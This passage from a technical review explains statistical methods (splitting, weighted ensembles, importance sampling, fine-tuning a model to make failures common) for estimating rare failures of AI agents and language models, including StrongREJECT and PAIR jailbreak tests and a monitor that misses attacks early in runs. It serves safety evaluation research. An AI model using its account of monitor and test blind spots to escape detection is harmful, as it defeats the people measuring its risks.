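Splitting uses the score only to rank runs and set levels, so any scores that put the runs in the same order work equally well. If the tester scores the file-store agent 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the steps it has taken, instead of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.02 and 1, the same runs reach the same levels. The estimate comes from counting those runs, so it doesn't change.

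The size of the score matters when a search adds it to another quantity. Suppose a searcher chooses the file-store agent's random outcomes, and its reward is their log-likelihood, as in adaptive stress testing, plus a bonus for each step towards the deletion. A run that never opens the folder has a log-likelihood of ln 0.9, or about −0.1. A run that opens the folder and then stops has ln 0.1 + ln 0.95, or about −2.35. With a bonus of one point per step, the second run totals −1.35, so the searcher learns to avoid runs that open the folder. With ten points per step, it totals 7.65, and the searcher learns to favour them. The eventual-failure probability would be almost useless as a bonus here, because opening the folder raises it by only 0.0009.

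Importance sampling also depends on the size of the scores, through the ratios between them. Petersen and colleagues note that the committor, h, gives the optimal way to steer a simulation towards a rare event. The tester multiplies the probability of each next step by the value of h after the step, divided by its value before. In the file store, the probability of opening the folder becomes 0.1 × 0.001/0.0001 = 1. The other two steps also become certain, so every run deletes the records, and weighting each run by 0.0001 gives the exact probability of failure. A single run would be enough, but the tester would need to know h already.

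### Knowing the score means knowing the answer

The value of the ideal score h at the start of a run is the failure probability, so a tester who knew h would not need to estimate that probability. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* points out that finding the whole function is usually much harder than estimating the failure probability alone.

The direct way to estimate h is to simulate many trajectories from each state, as *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025) describes for molecules. Once the file-store agent has opened the folder, h is 0.001, so estimating it with a relative error of 30% takes about 11,000 continuations. The estimate applies to that one transcript, and a differently worded transcript can have a different h.

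Guessing the shape of the function doesn't avoid the problem. Petersen and colleagues explain that a smooth function between the old state and the new one has to follow some route between them, and the chemist is still trying to find that route. Counting the file-store agent's steps has the same weakness.

A third approach is to learn h from data. For a molecule in equilibrium, a program can fit a function by making its value at one moment match its value a little later. This follows from the recursion, since h doesn't change on average as a trajectory continues. But a function that is 0 everywhere also meets this condition perfectly, so the program needs observed failures to rule it out.

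Chemists often calculate the committor only after they have run their simulations. *Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* (2017) maps the committor of a small molecule using 5,000 splitting runs with 100 copies each, and those runs already needed a workable score. It divides the possible configurations into cells and calculates the share of visits to each cell that belonged to trajectories that later reached the new state.

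Agent developers train predictors of eventual failure, but mostly for common failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) defines risk as the probability that the run fails, given its steps so far, rather than whether the current action is correct. With no time limit on the warning, it labels every partial trajectory of a failed run "failed", even those containing only harmless opening steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) also labels partial trajectories with the final outcome, and weights them so that long runs don't dominate training.

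Such predictors can be useful. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a program stopped runs once its predictor's confidence in the outcome reached at least 90%. On two benchmarks for tool-using agents, it stopped 45% and 37% of the runs early, and its predictions for those runs were right 84% and 90% of the time. That predictor was trained on plenty of successes and failures, but a tester who has seen one deletion in 10,000 runs has only one example of the failure to train on.

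A predictor may also be accurate because it recognises difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a predictor's skill remains when it compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Splitting from a fixed starting point needs this remaining skill, because all its runs have the same task and a predictor that has only learned which tasks are hard would give them all the same score.

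### How bad it is so far, and how it is likely to end

The ideal score for a partial trajectory is the chance that it will end in failure, whereas a judge that rates severity usually assesses how bad the trajectory has been so far. In the file store, opening the protected folder and listing its contents makes a deletion ten times as likely, but a judge could reasonably give this the same low rating as opening any other folder, because it does no harm. A judge might also give a high severity rating to an agent that has insulted the user and then finished its work, although the chance that it will delete the records is now zero.

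A severity rating roughly matches the chance of failure near the end of a run, when the harm is visible. Early on, the rating can be nearly the same for runs with very different prospects. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a small model writes 20-token stories and a classifier scores their toxicity, with 7 as the failure threshold. A story that begins with a "stubborn donkey" scores −1.19 after four tokens, −4.13 after eight, 0.68 after twelve, 6.33 after sixteen and 9.29 at the end. Two versions of a story about a mouse both scored above 1 after twelve tokens, higher than the donkey story, but the one that reached the end finished at 1.53. The example shows that the score can fall on the way to a failure, though it can't establish which opening was more likely to lead to one.

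Other early signals are weak too. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tests whether five measures of an agent's uncertainty predict that it will fail its task. It scores each measure by the chance that a failed run looks more uncertain than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, no measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through the run, and none reached 0.70 by 90% of the way through. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, rose to 0.85 only at the end. In *JANUS* (2026), a safety monitor let 28% of attacks succeed when it saw only the first quarter of a run, and 7.2% when it saw the whole run.

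*Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) describes a check that chemists use for scores of this kind. They collect configurations from which both outcomes are equally likely and see whether a proposed score gives them all about the same value. If the values spread widely or form two separate clusters, the score leaves out something that affects the outcome. A tester who can restart an agent partway through a run could apply the same check to partial trajectories that fail in about half of their restarts.

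### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues estimate failure probabilities with a relative of splitting, *weighted ensemble sampling*, that Huber and Kim introduced for molecular simulations in 1996. It keeps a fixed number of partial responses, each with a weight, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend every response by a few tokens, sampling normally from the model.
2. Sort the responses into groups that are meant to have similar chances of failing.
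3. Give each group the same number of places and fill them by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.

The estimate is the total weight of the completed responses that fail.

Suppose 1,000 runs of the file-store agent start with a weight of 0.001 each. About 100 open the folder and 900 don't. The tester resamples each group to 500 runs, so each run with the folder open now has a weight of 0.1/500 = 0.0002. About 25 of these 500 draft the command, with a total weight of 0.005. The tester then resamples the three resulting groups to about 333 runs each, so each run with a drafted command has a weight of about 0.000015. About 6.7 of these delete the records, with a total weight of about 0.0001.

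Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping, even a random one, as long as the grouping depends only on what has happened so far. The tester can therefore change the grouping method partway through. They prove this using the sum of each response's weight times its probability of eventual failure, h. This sum starts as the failure probability and ends as the estimate. On average, extending a response doesn't change its h, by the recursion, and redrawing a group doesn't change the group's contribution to the sum.

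The grouping does affect the variance, which builds up from two sources at each checkpoint. First, the next few tokens can raise or lower a response's chance of failing, which matters more if the response has a large weight. Second, redrawing each group adds the square of the group's total weight, divided by the number of copies, times the variance of h within the group. Redrawing adds no variance if every member of the group has the same h. To keep the variance from redrawing small, the tester only needs to group responses with similar h, without knowing the value of h or the right order of the groups.

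More groups are not always better, because each one gets fewer copies. If every group gets the same number of copies, doubling the number of groups reduces a checkpoint's contribution only if the variation within groups, weighted by the groups' squared probabilities, falls by more than half.

### Many failures, but a poor estimate

The main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. Each repetition used 14,336 responses and regrouped them every four tokens. For one prompt, about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet, about a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The efficiency column shows how many plain samples are equivalent to one response in the ensemble.

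| Grouping | Mean estimate ± spread (× 10⁻⁵) | Final responses that fail | Repetitions with no failure | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score so far | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 97.3% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 0.1% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Activations for eight tokens, then toxicity score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 76.7% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score was an excellent guide for finding a failure. Searches that used it found at least one in 94% of the repetitions, while plain sampling with the same number of responses would do so about 16% of the time. But the score was less efficient than plain sampling for estimating the probability of failure. If the score is uninformative in the first few tokens, the redrawing keeps or drops promising openings largely by luck, and later rounds fill the ensemble with descendants of the few that survived. Thousands of failing responses can share the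 same early text, and their total weight depends on which openings happened to survive. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a good estimate needs both frequent failures and adequate coverage of the different trajectories that contribute to the probability.

The best grouping in the table uses the model's activations at first, when there is little text to score for toxicity. It averages the final layer's activations over the tokens written so far and sorts the averages into 12 groups by similarity. After eight tokens, it switches to the toxicity score.

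The numbers are less certain than they look. The reported efficiencies match the paper's formula if the spreads are standard deviations. In that case, the standard error of the score-only mean over 40 repetitions is 4.79 × 10⁻⁵/√40, or about 0.76 × 10⁻⁵. The mean is 0.62 × 10⁻⁵ above the reference, which is less than one standard error, so it isn't clearly wrong. The reference is based on about 13 failures, which gives it a relative error of about 28%. The percentages of repetitions without a failure are multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the results come from 34 repetitions rather than 40.

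A method can also have a high efficiency figure while missing most of the failure probability. On another prompt, score-only grouping had an efficiency of 23.6, the highest listed for that prompt, but its mean estimate was 87.6% too low. An estimator that is right on average can produce this result if most repetitions come out far too low and a rare one comes out far too high. If 40 repetitions include none of the rare high ones, both the mean and the spread look small.

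The efficiency of 2.16 is also one of 32 results for different activations and switching points on the cabinet prompt. By the same formula, 24 of the 32 were more efficient than plain sampling, but 18 of those 24 had mean estimates at least 35% below the reference. Another setting overestimated the probability more than fivefold and had an efficiency of about 0.006. The experiment suggests that early information about where a response is heading can help, but doesn't show that it reliably doubles efficiency.

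### Changing the definition of failure afterwards

Every response in the ensemble comes from the original model, so the tester can apply a new failure test to the stored responses and add up the weights again. Importance sampling can be inaccurate here because it concentrates on failures under the old definition and may rarely sample the newly added ones. On a story prompt about a rhinoceros, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 without generating new responses. The error of one importance-sampling method rose from 7.5% to 60.9%, and that of another rose from 3.2% to 58.1%. The error of the weighted ensemble, using the grouping that starts from final-layer activations, fell from 3.7% to 1.2%.

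### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far a model helps with harmful tasks. They ran the method five times per request, with 1,024 responses each time, and took the reference from 10,000 plain samples. These are three of the six results for Llama:

| Request | Reference | Estimate, harm score only | Estimate, activations then harm score | Responses that fail, activations then harm score |
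|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.77% | 2.23% | 2.90% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.06% | 3.19% | 2.33% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.31% | 0.61% |

Starting with activations gave a smaller error than using the harm score alone in all twelve comparisons, which covered six kinds of request on each of two models. Five repetitions are too few to trust any one comparison, but the same result in all twelve is hard to explain by chance.

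The advantage over plain sampling is much less clear, because these failures are common enough to estimate by counting them. With the same 5,120 responses, plain sampling would have relative errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% on the three requests in the table. The better version of the weighted ensemble differed from the reference by 13.9%, 15.8% and 25.6%. For the hate request, it produced a smaller share of failures than plain sampling.

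The better signal also requires access to the model's activations, which a tester of a commercial agent doesn't have. The method still works without them, because the tester can group partial responses by the harm score throughout. Liu and colleagues also suggest grouping responses with a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, but they leave designing and testing such signals to future work.

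## What a graded score needs in order to stand in for the failure

Testers can't normally calculate the chance of eventual failure, so they have to use rougher scores. How rough a score can be depends on what they use it for. Yang and colleagues use the failure test to decide what counts as a failure, and the score only to direct the search.

A score that defined the failure would have to put every failing trajectory above some threshold and every harmless one below it, but a score that only guides the search doesn't have to separate them perfectly. If it rates a harmless trajectory highly, the failure test rejects that trajectory and the count stays correct. But the test is applied only to trajectories the search produces, so it can't detect failures that the score steers the search away from.

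### Three conditions

Yang and colleagues require three things of a graded score that stands in for the failure. It has to vary among trajectories that don't fail, raising it has to raise the failure rate, and it has to be high for all the important kinds of failure.

In the file store, the number of steps taken meets the first condition, which the verdict fails. It also meets the second, because each step makes a deletion more likely. The number of times the agent mentions the protected records might not meet the second. Even if the agent mentions them more in failing runs than in ordinary ones, a search that raises this count may find runs in which the agent keeps reminding itself to leave them alone. A correlation across ordinary runs therefore can't establish that raising a score will make failure more likely.

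The third condition is about *recall*, the share of all failure probability that lies in the high-scoring region. *Precision* is the share of that region that is failure. Ideally, the score is about equally high for all failures, because a search will favour those that score higher than others.

| Score in the file store | Varies among non-failures? | Does raising it raise the failure rate? | High for all failures? |
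|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, 0 or 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions of the protected records | Yes | Not necessarily | Not if the agent deletes them without comment |
| One particular delete command | Yes | Yes | Only if no other command deletes the records |
| Steps taken | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is only one route |

### False alarms and omissions

For estimation, Yang and colleagues need a score with high recall but treat high precision as optional. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. The whole sequence is hard to score, but every failure of this kind includes a delete command, so the tester can score the command alone and still have complete recall. Precision is low because many high-scoring runs issue the command without the permissions, but the failure test rejects those runs, and the tester loses only the trials spent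 on them.

A necessary condition helps only if it rules out many runs. Using a tool is also necessary for the deletion, but almost every run uses one, so searching for tool use would be little better than plain sampling.

The error formula for importance sampling shows the difference between the two faults. Suppose a tester alters the agent so that a share r of its runs fail, draws N runs, and weights each failing run by its original probability divided by its altered one. The relative variance of the estimate is

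((1 − r)/r + D/r) / N,

where D measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of the different failures. D is 0 if it raised them all by the same factor. Low precision makes r small, while low recall makes D large.

The file store has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the score rates every deletion highly, D is 0, and one in ten of the altered agent's runs is a deletion, 1,000 runs give a relative error of 9.5%. If half the runs were deletions, the error would be 3.2%. With only one in ten, the tester can reach that same precision by doing nine times as many runs.

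Now suppose the score has a recall of 0.6. The altered agent produces the highly rated deletions in half its runs, but the remaining deletions occur at a tenth of their original rate, 4 in a million instead of 40. A set of 1,000 runs contains about 500 deletions, normally all highly rated. The estimate is then about 0.6 in 10,000, and its error appears to be 3%, although the true rate is 1 in 10,000. In about one set out of 250, a deletion of the other kind occurs. Its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, a hundred times too high.

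The average estimate over all repetitions is exactly right, but 249 out of 250 repetitions give an estimate that is too low and looks precise. In this example, D is about 20,000 and the true relative error is about 630%, twice that of plain sampling with the same number of runs.

### When one failure is enough

For a tester who only wants to find a failure, the asymmetry is reversed, and false alarms matter more than missed failures. Suppose one score rates every failure highly, but only 1 in 1,000 of its highly rated runs fails. Another score rates highly only 2% of failures, weighted by probability, but half of its highly rated runs fail. If highly rated runs are equally easy to find under both scores, the tester needs about 1,000 of them to find a failure with the first score and about two with the second. However, an estimate of the failure probability that counted only the failures rated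 highly by the second score would be 50 times too low.

Recall matters again if the search finds nothing and the tester wants to conclude that the agent is safe, because an unsuccessful search provides little evidence about failures that the score rates low.

A search for the most likely failure needs a score that rates that particular failure highly, and high recall doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example of a thousand justifications and one clean-up command, a score that rates only the justifications highly has a recall of 91% but misses the clean-up command, which is the most likely single failure.

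### Changing the model to make failures common

Yang and colleagues apply these ideas in a method they call *Iterative Unalignment*. It trains a small set of added parameters so that a copy of the model produces higher-scoring outputs. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original's, and the program strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After training, the tester draws new outputs from the copy, applies the failure test and reweights the failures as above.

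The penalty can't make up for low recall, because the program adjusts the penalty using the weights of outputs it has already drawn. Those weights contain no information about failures the copy never produced.

The method was tested on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these, 246 occur when a particular token appears in a short continuation, such as "Sorceress" within 50 tokens of "Once upon a time". Another 63 occur when a simple profanity classifier rates the continuation above a threshold. The last ten require three particular tokens, in a fixed order or in any order.

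These events are harmless, but they make it possible to check the estimates. For a single token, Yang and colleagues generated about a million ordinary continuations and added up the model's probability of producing the token at each position until it first appeared. This gives a precise reference even if the token never appears, with a relative error of about 1% for the rarest events. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion continuations to reach a relative error of 10% for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

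They measure the error of an estimate in powers of ten. An estimate ten times too high or too low has an error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. They repeat each estimate many times and report the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of the errors don't exceed. The average squared error would be less reliable, because it can depend on huge overestimates too rare to show up in a limited number of repetitions, like the one-in-250 case above. But the 95th percentile penalizes moderate losses of recall only slightly. An estimate that misses 40% of the failure probability has an error of only 0.22.

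### Large gains for single tokens, smaller ones for combinations

The largest gains were for single tokens. For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token continuations by GPT-2, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method reduced computing time by a factor of about 950 for these continuations and about 1,750 for ten-token continuations.

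Yang and colleagues report an average gain of more than 800-fold for single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The supporting figures are geometric means for GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and all exceed 800 at every accuracy level shown. Across all 80 single-token tests below 10⁻⁷, including those on Gemma-2, the median gain was 5,670-fold. With only 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events in this range averaged 1.17 on a log₁₀ scale, or a factor of about 15.

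The gains were much smaller for combinations of tokens. The table shows four of the ten, at the same factor-of-ten accuracy. A gain below 1 means that the method is less efficient than plain sampling.

| Required tokens | Probability | Gain in samples | Gain in computing, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.42 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 |
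| "the", "was", "village", any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 58 | 0.56 |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

Events that can happen in any order are harder because the copy has to cover every possible order without favouring one. In the first row, which has about the same probability as the file-store deletion, the method took more than twice as much computation as plain sampling. Its training run was set at 38,400 continuations, while plain sampling needed only about 29,000 to reach the required accuracy.

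The tests also used exceptionally good scores. When a single token defined the event, the score was that token's average log-probability. Yang and colleagues chose such scores to isolate the problem of building a good altered model. The results therefore show how much a tester can gain from a good score, but not how to find one for a deletion by an agent with tools.

Yang and colleagues ran one small experiment with mismatched scores. They took a copy of GPT-2 trained to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. One event required only "connect". Some also accepted other words, so the score missed part of the event (low recall). Others required additional words, so the score covered too much (low precision). The error was lowest for the exact match and grew with the mismatch in both directions. They conclude that a score for a broader condition can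 still be useful, but call the result preliminary. One model copy and five events are too few to show how much worse low recall is than low precision.

The method needs the model's weights for training and its token probabilities for reweighting. A developer has both, but an outside tester of a commercial agent normally has neither.

### The same score with other search methods

Even a good score can fail if the search uses it badly. Yang and colleagues also tried *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, a relative of splitting that extends many partial outputs at once and repeatedly copies the most promising ones. They chose which outputs to copy using the target token's log-probability, looking two tokens ahead. Across ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. The copying filled the set with descendants of a few high-scoring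 openings, much as the toxicity score did in weighted ensemble sampling.

They also compared their method with a training-free one from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). This second method cuts a complete output at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. It keeps the new version if the score is higher. If the score is lower by Δ, it keeps the new version with probability e^(−λΔ), where λ sets how strongly the search favours high scores. It runs a chain of these steps at several values of λ, then reweights the combined results to recover the original probabilities.

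Both methods used the target token's log-probability as the score. The rewriting method had 1.38 times the computing budget of a single estimate with Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Target token | Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Rewriting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| "atten" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "iminary" | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
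| "sembly" | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Yang and colleagues blame the rewriting, which changes one output at a time and can miss isolated groups of failures. Their settings may also have contributed, as they used values of λ from 0.1 to 1 for every event, without tuning. Even at λ = 1, an output's weight rises only by a factor of 2.7 when its average log-probability rises by one unit, which makes the token almost three times as likely at a typical position. The search made "mere" less than twice as common as in ordinary sampling. A stronger preference for high scores might have reached the rarer tokens, but it could also have slowed the chains' convergence.

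### What the rewriting method was built for

Dorman and colleagues wanted to map the extremes of a graded quantity and see what the rare outputs look like, rather than estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. They studied TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the children's-story model that Liu and colleagues used. They asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability index based on word and sentence length. They also studied outputs that the model gives an unusually high or low probability.

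Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, the method reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could. Some of the least readable outputs were long strings of a repeated syllable, "ru", which the model still gave a fairly high probability. Repetition is easy to detect while the model is writing, so it could warn of low readability before the text is complete and can be scored.

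Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference values for the rarest outputs. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of their estimates for these outputs by nearly 100%, so they regard these estimates as probably correct to within an order of magnitude.

They too distinguish the quantity they study from the quantity that directs the search, although they use the same one for both in their experiments. They say that when a property is zero for almost every output, a tester needs a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with it. The basic version of their method needs only completions, not weights or token probabilities, but the tester must be able to make the model continue from a chosen point.

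### Learning a score from known failures

A tester who has examples of the failure can learn a score from them instead of designing one by hand. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns each trial into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and scores new trials by how close they are to known failures. It then uses this score for subset simulation. The paper tests several geometric definitions of closeness, such as position along the line from the average normal trial to the average failure.

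Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted a failure when a small random change made a classifier misread an image. They tried 13 scores on 50 images and tested the best five on another 100. The average failure probability was 0.40%, and all five scores gave estimates within about 0.3% of that value. Subset simulation with an older, hand-designed score gave an estimate of 0.96%, and its average absolute error per image was about 400 to 500 times larger than with the five scores.

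The test shows that a learned score can work, but not that it saves much computation. SCARCE used between 660,000 and 715,000 trials per image, and the reference came from a million trials of plain sampling. For an image with a failure probability of 0.4%, plain sampling needs about 25,000 trials to reach a relative error of 10%.

The second test concerned harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B under PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt over several turns. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the replies, and the embeddings came from Llama Guard's internal activations. A tester could therefore use an open-weight judge to score the replies of a commercial model.

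Wang and colleagues made the failure rare by assuming that only a small share of users attack. If 1 in 1,000 users attacks and 10% of attacks succeed, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. But a tester who accepts this assumption only needs to measure the success rate of attacks and multiply it by 0.001. Wang and colleagues calculated their own reference values this way.

The score that had been best on MNIST was by far the worst here, with estimates off by about 40 times the reference value on average. Another of the top five on MNIST, based on a scaled distance to the known failures, had an average error of 57%. The scaling magnified differences in 56 of the 64 embedding dimensions, which contained little but noise. The best score, the position along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, had an average error of 2.6%.

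That 2.6% is the difference from reference values that were uncertain, with intervals extending 27.9% to either side on average. If these are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from the references by about 11%. A difference of only 2.6% suggests that the estimates and the references shared sampling error, which would happen if both came from the same labelled conversations. Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within the uncertainty of the references.

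There is also a proof that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of a high score, provided the estimate for each level isn't too high on average. This gives a lower bound on the true probability but no upper bound, so a tester could still underestimate the risk.

### Correcting for precision and recall

On the language-model data, SCARCE estimates the probability of a high score and then converts it into a failure probability. The trials that both score highly and fail can be counted in two ways:

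P(high score) × precision = P(failure) × recall.

Dividing by recall gives

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Suppose 1,000 of a million runs score highly and 200 of those fail, so precision is 0.2. The failure probability then depends on recall, which is unknown. If recall is 0.5, the 200 are half of all failures, and the probability is 0.001 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. If recall is 0.1, they are a tenth of all failures, and the probability is 20 in 10,000.

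Unlike in Iterative Unalignment, low precision can bias this estimate, because the failure test affects the estimate only through the correction. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users attacks, and a harmless request is a thousandth as likely as an attack to score highly. Harmless requests then produce about as many high scores as attacks do, so a correction measured on attacks alone would about double the estimate.

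The correction also contains less information than it seems to, because precision divided by recall is just the number of failures divided by the number of high scores. In a labelled set with 100 failures and 250 high scores, where 50 trials are both, precision is 50/250 and recall is 50/100. The 50 cancels, leaving a ratio of 100/250. If the labelled set is a random sample from the reference distribution, the tester can estimate the failure probability directly from it. If it isn't, the tester has to assume that the ratio of failures to high scores is the same in the labelled set and the reference distribution.

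That assumption failed when Wang and colleagues applied the correction from PAIR to conversations with another kind of attack. With 1 in 1,000 users attacking, the estimate was 0.58 times the target value. After they measured precision and recall again on the new conversations, the same score gave an estimate of 1.03 times the target.

### Measuring recall without fooling oneself

A tester can measure precision fairly easily by applying the failure test to a random sample of high-scoring runs. Recall also depends on failures that score low, which a search guided by the score rarely finds. Recall measured on failures that the score helped to find is therefore too high.

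Suppose the true recall is 0.1, and a tester finds 200 failures in 1,000 high-scoring runs and two in 1,000 low-scoring runs. Low-scoring runs are 999 times as common as high-scoring ones, so each failure among them has to count 999 times as much. With those weights, the estimated recall is about 0.09, close to the true value. Without them, it is 200 out of 202, or 99%, and the formula gives about 2 failures in 10,000 runs instead of 20.

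Two failures are too few for a reliable figure, and the tester would find none in about one such check out of six. With 10,000 low-scoring runs, the tester would expect about 18 failures if recall is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

Checking the low-scoring runs is plain sampling again, with the same limits. If 10,000 of them contain no failure, failures that the score misses could still occur in up to about 3 in 10,000 low-scoring runs, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would take about three million low-scoring runs without a failure.

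## How a graded score misleads a search

### A route the score doesn't see

In most of the examples so far, the file-store agent could delete the protected records by only one route. Suppose it can also run the clean-up script, and that in 3 of every 10,000 runs the script deletes the records without the agent ever opening the folder. The failure probability then rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000. A run on the new route includes none of the three steps, so its step count is 0, and the recall of the step count is only one quarter.

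The result of splitting now depends on what the tester does with low-scoring runs. If the tester discards every first-stage run that doesn't open the folder, the calculation leaves out the script deletions. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000 every time, and a larger test makes it more precise without correcting the error.

The tester can instead let the low-scoring runs finish, apply the failure test to them and count every deletion. Each of the 1,000 first-stage runs stands for a thousandth of the total probability, so one script deletion adds 10 in 10,000 to the estimate. The expected number of script deletions is 0.3, which adds 3 in 10,000, so the estimate is right on average. But no single repetition is likely to come close to 4:

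| Script deletions among the 1,000 runs | Chance | Estimate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 1 |
| One | 22% | about 11 |
| Two or more | 4% | about 21 or more |

Repeating the procedure a few times may not reveal the problem. Five repetitions have a 22% chance of containing no script deletion. Their estimates would then agree on about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13%, and the true value would be far outside any interval the tester calculated from them.

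A method has what statisticians call *apparent bias* when it is right on average but almost every result a tester sees is too low. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) proved that splitting has this weakness when the usual route to an intermediate level differs from the usual route to the failure. Splitting then makes most of its copies in places that seldom lead to the failure. As the failure becomes rarer, the chance that the estimate leaves out the usual route to it approaches 1, unless the number of trials grows fast enough to find that route.

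They tested this on two queues in a row, where the rare event was a build-up in both and they could calculate the exact probabilities for comparison. In one version, the first queue typically grew too long and then drained into the second, but the splitting levels were designed for queues that grow together. After 16 hours of computing and about 12 billion simulated steps, one estimate was five orders of magnitude too low. In another version, the queues did grow together and the estimates were much better, but one 99% confidence interval was still far from the true value.

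### Two routes and two scores

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) that adaptive multilevel splitting gives estimates that are right on average for any score and any number of trials, if the program handles ties correctly. Their proof assumes that every failure lies above the final level. A step count that scores script deletions as 0 breaks this assumption, so the tester has to count those deletions separately.

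They also measured how much the score matters in practice. They simulated a particle that starts in one low-energy state and very rarely reaches another before it falls back. It can reach the second state through an upper or a lower channel. They ran two million repetitions with each score, each with 100 trials. The table covers only the repetitions in which at least one trial succeeded and all successful trials used the same channel.

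| Score | Only the upper channel | Average estimate | Only the lower channel | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 45% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 52% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Horizontal position | 0.08% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

When the score was distance from the start, the overall average was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, with a narrow confidence interval. When the score was horizontal position, fewer than one repetition in 1,000 relied on the upper channel alone, but these contributed about three quarters of the average. A tester who ran 100 repetitions would have a 92% chance of seeing none of them, in which case the tester would report about a third of the true probability. The calculated error would also be much too small, because it would be based on the same 100 results.

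The second channel caused this, not the rarity of the event. In another model, Bréhier and colleagues could give the landscape either one route or two. Four different scores gave estimates with similar spreads when there was one route, but adding a second made the estimates based on horizontal position far more erratic than the rest. The choice of score can also distort what the search shows about the events themselves. In the simple models of *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), its most striking effect was on how long the successful trajectories took.

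Bréhier and colleagues suggest choosing a score that keeps the relative likelihood of the routes about the same from level to level. With the step count, that likelihood changes greatly, since the script route accounts for none of the runs that open the folder but three quarters of all deletions.

This rule also explains why losing a route sometimes doesn't affect the estimate. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, tried a problem with four symmetrical failure regions. Of 50 runs of subset simulation, one found a single region, 11 found two, 29 found three and nine found all four. Because the regions are mirror images, the chance of moving up a level is the same in each, so the average over three regions equals the average over four, although Breitung expects the missed regions to cause underestimates. An engineer who wanted to know every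 way the system could fail would still have missed at least one in 41 of the 50 runs.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend checking for a missed route by running the test with several scores and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. At one low temperature, the intervals still didn't overlap after six million repetitions, which showed that the estimates were unreliable. This check works only if the scores don't all miss the same routes. A count of steps and a count of commands inside the protected folder would agree perfectly because both leave out the script, but a score based on how many files a command could delete would account for it.

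Errors in importance sampling can go unnoticed in the same way. According to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), a badly chosen distribution can give unstable estimates, and the tester may not be able to tell until they have drawn a massive number of samples.

### Scores that rise towards a dead end

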